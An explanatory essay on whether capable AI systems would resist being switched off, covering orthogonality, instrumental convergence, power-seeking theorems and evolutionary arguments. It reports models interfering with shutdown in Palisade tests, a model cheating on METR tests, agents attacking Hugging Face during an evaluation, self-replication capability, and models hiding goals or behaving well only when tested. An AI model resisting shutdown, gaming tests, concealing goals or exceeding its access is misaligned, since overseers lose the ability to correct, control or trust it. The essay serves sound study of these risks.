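Having something to lose might change how a machine responds when somebody tries to switch it off, whether or not it makes the machine more intelligent. Yudkowsky's definition suggests that many capable systems would have a reason to resist being switched off, even if none of their predecessors had to struggle to survive. Some people who start from evolution expect no resistance, while others expect it to increase with each generation of AI.

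### Any goal at any level of intelligence

The formula for optimisation power works with any preference ordering. If a programmer reverses the way a chess program scores positions, the program will search just as thoroughly for losing moves. The definition doesn't link a high score to any particular goal, so a system could in principle be brilliant at curing diseases or at counting grains of sand. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this the orthogonality thesis in 2012. He wrote that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, take "more or less" to allow for paradoxes, such as a system whose goal is to become less intelligent.

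The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, so it cannot show what is likely. The forum post *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people defend the possibility and then reason as if they had shown that hostile AI is probable. Developers also don't pick goals at random. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow thinks it is fair to object that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to perform that task than any of the countless other things a mind could want. Orthogonality therefore predicts little by itself. It gives a reason not to infer a system's goals from its ability, but learning what those goals are requires studying how developers trained the system.

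### Müller and Cannon's objection

Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others combine orthogonality with the claim that AI may far surpass human intelligence and escape human control. They conclude that AI could end humanity, because a system beyond anyone's control might have almost any goal. Müller and Cannon accept both premises but think "intelligence" means something different in each. Orthogonality is true of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. The claim about escaping control concerns human-like general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on ends. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow his orders, with a general, who also has to decide which battles are worth fighting.

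Müller and Cannon argue that neither kind of intelligence makes both premises true. A program that only searches for good moves in the board game Go is harmless because it has no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it cannot win if somebody turns it off, which requires looking beyond the game. But a system that can do that might also realise that some things matter more than winning. An adult playing chess with a small child, for example, may decide to lose because the point is for both of them to enjoy it. They see no principled reason why a system should be capable of one of these thoughts and not the other.

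Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the system could have both thoughts, but that considering a claim is different from accepting it. For example, more intelligence does not make anyone more likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. Whether the system accepts that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal, depends on what "better" means. If it means "leads to more wins at Go", the claim is false, and a very intelligent Go player will reject it. If it means "causes less suffering", the system can agree and carry on as before, because it does not care about suffering.

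The system could also consider changing its goal. Suppose its goal is to have as many paperclips as possible, and somebody suggests that it preserve ecosystems instead. It can judge the suggestion only by the number of paperclips that would result, and by that standard the change is nearly always a mistake. Häggström allows for exceptions, such as when a more powerful AI promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the system changes its goal, and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds if the system refuses. The system would then change its goal because doing so would result in more paperclips.

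*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) denies that instrumental rationality requires a system to preserve its goals. The claim has some merit, since a woman who no longer wants to be a pianist is not irrational when she stops practising. But Häggström's argument concerns the moment before the change, when the system still has the old goal and must decide whether to give it up.

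Häggström admits that his reply would fail if three disputed claims were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that any agent that knows them will act on them. He is sceptical, but concedes that his reply is partly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligent system can have a stable goal like making paperclips. Even if all three claims were true, humans might not be safe. If morality required maximising pleasure, a superintelligence might replace people with matter arranged to feel more of it. There are also intermediate possibilities, in which reflection leads systems towards one of a limited number of goals, depending on where they start.

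Häggström is right that the argument need not change the meaning of "intelligence" halfway. Both premises can use cross-domain optimisation, which includes looking outside a board game for ways to win it but not judging whether winning is worthwhile. Müller and Cannon's comparison with people still casts doubt on the assumption of a single fixed goal. People have many conflicting goals and revise some in light of others. A language model that learned from human writing may be more like people in this respect than like a paperclip maximiser.

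### Why most goals seem to favour staying in operation

For most goals, a system that chooses actions by their results has a reason to keep working, gain money and computing power, and keep the same goal, because each of these helps it reach that goal. For example, a robot can't fetch the coffee if somebody has switched it off. Steve Omohundro and Bostrom both described this pattern, which is called instrumental convergence. The argument doesn't depend on a system having ancestors or instincts, so it applies equally to an animal, a language-model agent and a machine that appeared by accident.

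Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned this reasoning into theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They define an agent's power in a state as roughly how well it could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have. In one of their examples, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down permanently. Each state has a reward, and the agent wants the highest average reward in the long run. It can stay forever in one state in the left-hand room, in either of two states in the right-hand room, or in the shutdown state.

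If we shuffle any assignment of rewards among the states in every possible way, each of the four places where the agent can stay will be the best of the four equally often. One of the three outside shutdown will therefore be best at least three-quarters of the time. Turner and colleagues had proved that avoiding shutdown is optimal in at least half of the arrangements, and Turner and Tadepalli (2022) raised this bound to three-quarters in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They add that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one in a million ways of assigning rewards to states would make it best to die at once.

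Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, shows how much this depends on counting states. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states that the agent can never leave and where it can only do harmless things, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has ten states and the rooms still have three places to stay, the best of the thirteen is in Dreamland about 77 per cent of the time. By the original reasoning, most agents would go there voluntarily, and the danger would have an easy solution. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that the ten states are practically the same, then counting states is not a good guide to what it would do.

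The same problem arose for the bit score, where a longer printer made an easy task look harder. A defender of the theorems can answer that goals depend on the differences between outcomes outside shutdown, but not on the differences between ten ways of counting sheep. This is plausible, but it is a claim about which goals systems are likely to have, and no theorem about shuffled rewards can establish it. Thorstad makes the related point that a real agent acts on the values it has, even if most rearrangements of those values would favour something else.

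### From useful to pursued

Something can be useful for a goal without being worth pursuing. Gallow observes that being a billionaire would help him achieve many of his ends, but he won't try to become one, because trying would take time and would probably fail. The same is true of avoiding shutdown. Suppose a system has a 90 per cent chance of finishing its task if it stays on, and its developers have a 20 per cent chance of finishing the task without it. If the system resists shutdown, it has a 50 per cent chance of staying on, and if it is switched off anyway, the developers will abandon the task. Resisting then gives the task a 45 per cent chance of getting done, compared with 20 per cent if the system doesn't resist. But if the developers had a 60 per cent chance of finishing the task themselves, the system would do better to let them switch it off.

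Gallow asks what a perfectly rational agent would do if its desires were a random sample of all possible desires. He finds that the agent leans towards choices that leave less to chance, towards preserving its desires, and towards choices that give it more options later. He does not find better than even odds that it will promote its own survival, improve its own thinking or gather resources. For example, an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to do any research first, since that would delay the delivery.

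This result is close to that of Turner and colleagues, although the two appear to conflict. If an agent must choose between one future in which it survives and one in which it does not, and nobody knows anything about its desires, it is equally likely to prefer either. If surviving would instead let it choose later among three futures, each as likely to be its favourite as the future in which it does not survive, the chance that it prefers to survive is three-quarters. The agent tends to prefer having later choices, and this favours survival only where survival provides them. It often does, but a system that expects its developers to carry on its work may lose little by shutting down.

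Random desires are the most doubtful part of this method. One critic objected that a real agent would value similar worlds similarly, which Gallow's distribution does not require. Gallow replied that he had used the most natural distribution he could think of and would welcome a better one. This is reasonable, because anyone who claims that most goals favour survival needs some way of counting goals. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that the argument needs an account of what promoting a goal means. For example, a lottery ticket slightly raises the chance of becoming rich, but it is not obvious that everyone who wants to be rich has a reason to buy one.

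These doubts matter less when an agent could gain a great deal of power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* points out that an agent able to bring about any outcome with certainty could do at least as well by its own standards as in any other position. Almost any agent that maximises expected utility should therefore find near-absolute power tempting, unless it already expects to do very well without it or the drawbacks of seeking it are too great. The argument gives much less reason to expect power-seeking in a world of many powerful people and AIs, where nobody can hope for such power and seeking it is risky.

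One agent can have power without reducing another's. The same paper gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept any suggestion. Each of them therefore has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises only when they want different things and will not defer.

Thorstad emphasises that all this is far from a catastrophe, which would require a system to want power so much that it would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Nearly everyone finds money useful, yet few people would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about others and about the law. He accepts that training can produce goals nobody intended. In one experiment, an agent rewarded for having few visibly dry tomato plants put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. But he thinks such mistakes become rarer as systems learn from more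 varied data. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons.

The refusal is evidence that a model can understand the limits people would put on a goal, which the tomato agent could not do. It is weaker evidence about what a model will do during a long task with a score to maximise. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in METR's tests, though it could probably have explained why cheating was wrong.

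### Machines that never had to survive

Natural selection explains why humans and other animals try to stay alive. According to Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argued in 2019 that AI will not develop a drive for dominance, however intelligent it becomes, because AI is not a product of natural selection. In their view, people who expect such a drive are projecting their own evolutionary history onto machines.

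This is a sound application of the origin claim, but it covers only one way a system could come to avoid shutdown. An animal's fear of death is close to a final goal, and it persists even when the animal's death would serve some other purpose. Instrumental convergence predicts a more conditional avoidance of shutdown. A system that wants to finish a report has a reason to stay on only until the report is finished, and if shutting down would help the report, it has a reason to shut down. Zador and LeCun give a good reason not to expect a survival instinct, but their argument does not remove the instrumental reason, which depends on what a system is trying to do now.

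### Competition or domestication

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI will have an evolutionary history. In his view, AI systems meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection (variation, unequal reproduction and inheritance), because there are many models, companies keep the more successful ones, and later models are built with features from earlier ones. He predicts that competing companies and governments will hand over more and more decisions to the most effective systems. He expects those systems to be deceptive, power-seeking and only weakly bound by morality, because selection usually favours selfishness.

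Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets the same conditions, since dogs vary, puppies inherit their parents' temperament, and breeders decide which dogs reproduce. Breeders of many kinds of dog have selected gentle, obedient animals and prevented aggressive ones from breeding, which has produced the opposite of selfishness. Blind selection favours whatever keeps an organism alive and reproducing, while breeders can select for any trait they want. So far, people decide which AI systems to build, copy and release, and GPT-5 did not arise from GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild.

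They argue that AI development is a poor example of Darwinian evolution in other respects. An animal inherits its genes from its parents, with small random changes, but AI developers copy ideas from rival companies, redesign whole systems at once, and can foresee some of the effects of their changes. The more that intelligent agents direct the process, the less reason there is to expect the results that blind selection produces.

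Hendrycks could answer that competition forces developers to select traits that none of them wants. Boudry and Friederich reply that competing airlines have made flying much safer, because passengers care about safety, regulators insist on it, and an accident can ruin a company. Pan Am's security lapses before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. They make a similar argument about nuclear power. But they acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than either, because people can use it for almost anything and nobody fully understands how the models work. Engineers can list the ways a reactor's cooling might fail, but they have no comparable list for a system that can do most kinds of office work.

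Domestication does not guarantee safety, either. Breeders have also produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill. Breeders can also select only for traits they can observe. If a model behaves well because it recognises that its developers are testing it, selecting for good behaviour may favour models that are good at recognising tests. Boudry and Friederich object that a model would already need to be selfish to deceive its developers about its selfishness, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. But even an unselfish system could have an instrumental reason to hide any goal that its developers might remove. Instrumental convergence, which Boudry and Friederich deliberately leave aside, therefore supplies the starting point for deception that they say is missing.

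Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case, in which AI systems copy themselves without human permission, vary, and compete for computing power and money. Selection would then be blind, as it is for the descendants of a domestic animal that has gone feral and chooses its own mates. Over many generations, Boudry and Friederich would expect this to produce systems that strive to survive and resist being switched off. Even then, they think highly intelligent systems might plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection.

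### Selection for intelligence itself

The philosopher Nick Land draws a different conclusion from the same emphasis on process. He argues that a mind must be driven to think, so it can become extremely intelligent only if it has a strong will to think. He therefore doubts that a vastly intelligent system could keep serving a fixed and arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips. On this view, as systems become more intelligent, they tend to break free of the goals that others gave them, and selection favours minds that want to become more intelligent.

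One way to defend this is to imagine a mind with several parts. A simple part scores possible futures by the number of paperclips in them, while the other parts plan, remember and learn. As the other parts become more capable, they may develop drives of their own and find ways around the simple one. Humans have similarly found ways around evolution's rewards for food and sex by dieting and using contraception.

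The standard answer is that the will to think can be instrumental. A system that wanted paperclips above all could spend billions of years improving its own intelligence and start making paperclips only near the end, because greater intelligence would let it make more of them. It would think as hard as Land requires without valuing thought for its own sake. Selection might eliminate goals that discourage a system from becoming more intelligent, such as wanting to stay exactly as it is, but a huge number of other goals would survive.

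The human example is also ambiguous. It suggests that a simple process has trouble giving a complicated mind a lasting goal, but people who fear AI use it to argue that developers will fail to instil the goals they intend. Neither side can infer from it that the new goals will be good. People diet and use contraceptives for many reasons, but seldom to become more intelligent.

### A capable system facing shutdown

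The table applies each view to a capable system that learns its developers are about to switch it off. The entries for Land, and for Müller and Cannon, extend their general arguments about goals to this case.

| View | Expected response | What would change the response |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonality and instrumental convergence | It resists if staying on serves its goal and resistance seems worth the risk | A goal that shutdown serves, or that puts obedience first |
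| Müller and Cannon | It may ask whether its goal justifies resisting | A good moral argument |
| Zador and LeCun | It does not resist, because it has no instinct to survive | Developers who deliberately build in such an instinct |
| Hendrycks | It resists, and its successors resist more strongly | Weaker competition between developers |
| Boudry and Friederich | It does whatever its developers have selected for, which is probably to comply | Many generations of copying outside human control |
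| Land | It resists if shutdown would stop intelligence from growing | A shutdown that makes way for a more intelligent successor |

The last column is more useful for testing these views, because several of them allow both resistance and compliance. Resistance that comes from a survival instinct should persist when developers reword the system's task, while resistance for an instrumental reason should disappear once the task no longer requires the system to stay on.

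### Evidence from tests and incidents

In 2025, the non-profit Palisade Research tested what language models do when a shutdown is about to interrupt a series of simple tasks. Some models, including OpenAI's o3, sometimes interfered with the shutdown and kept working, in some runs even after being told to allow it. Many people took this as a sign of self-preservation.

The models had instructions to complete the tasks and to allow the shutdown, and researchers at Google DeepMind suggested instead that the models interfered because it was unclear which took priority. When the researchers stated explicitly that allowing the shutdown mattered more, the models they tested stopped interfering. Palisade later reported that clearer instructions reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it in every model.

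The effect of the wording is good evidence against a strong survival instinct, at least in the models that complied. It is much weaker evidence against instrumental convergence, though people often present it as a refutation. A model has a reason to stay on if its goal is to finish its tasks, but not if its goal is to obey the shutdown first. Changing the instruction changed the goal, and the behaviour changed as the theory implies. But the tests do not confirm the theory, because a model that misjudged which instruction its user cared about would behave the same way. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary how much staying on helps with the task while keeping the instructions equally clear.

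In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking ability. This provides evidence from a less simple setting. METR investigated the agents' behaviour and reasoning, and reported in August that they seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked. It did not identify survival or replication as the main motive.

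If METR is right, the agents sought information and access as a means to a narrow end, as instrumental convergence describes. Zador and LeCun's argument gives little reassurance here, because the agents did not need a survival instinct to do serious harm. The incident also complicates the comparison with dogs, because developers had selected these agents partly for success on scored tasks, and an interest in the scorer may be a side effect of that selection. However, motives are hard to infer from a model's written reasoning, which may not reflect what caused its behaviour, and one incident is not enough to establish how common such motives are.

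The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that the success rate of the best models on tasks related to self-replication rose from under 5 per cent in 2023 to over 60 per cent in 2025. Researchers set these tasks in a controlled environment, so the results show that models are increasingly able to do what self-replication requires, but not that they have it as a goal.

Models' ability to copy themselves still matters for Boudry and Friederich's argument, which relies on people controlling which systems get copied. While models could not copy themselves, nobody had to do anything to keep them domesticated. As they gain the ability, keeping them domesticated depends increasingly on security measures and on what developers train them to do. For Hendrycks's prediction to come true, a model would have to escape, and selection would then have to act on its copies for long enough that the ones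 better at avoiding shutdown became more common. Neither AISI's results nor the attack on Hugging Face shows this happening, but researchers could look for early signs by giving successive generations of models the same shutdown test, with equally clear instructions each time.
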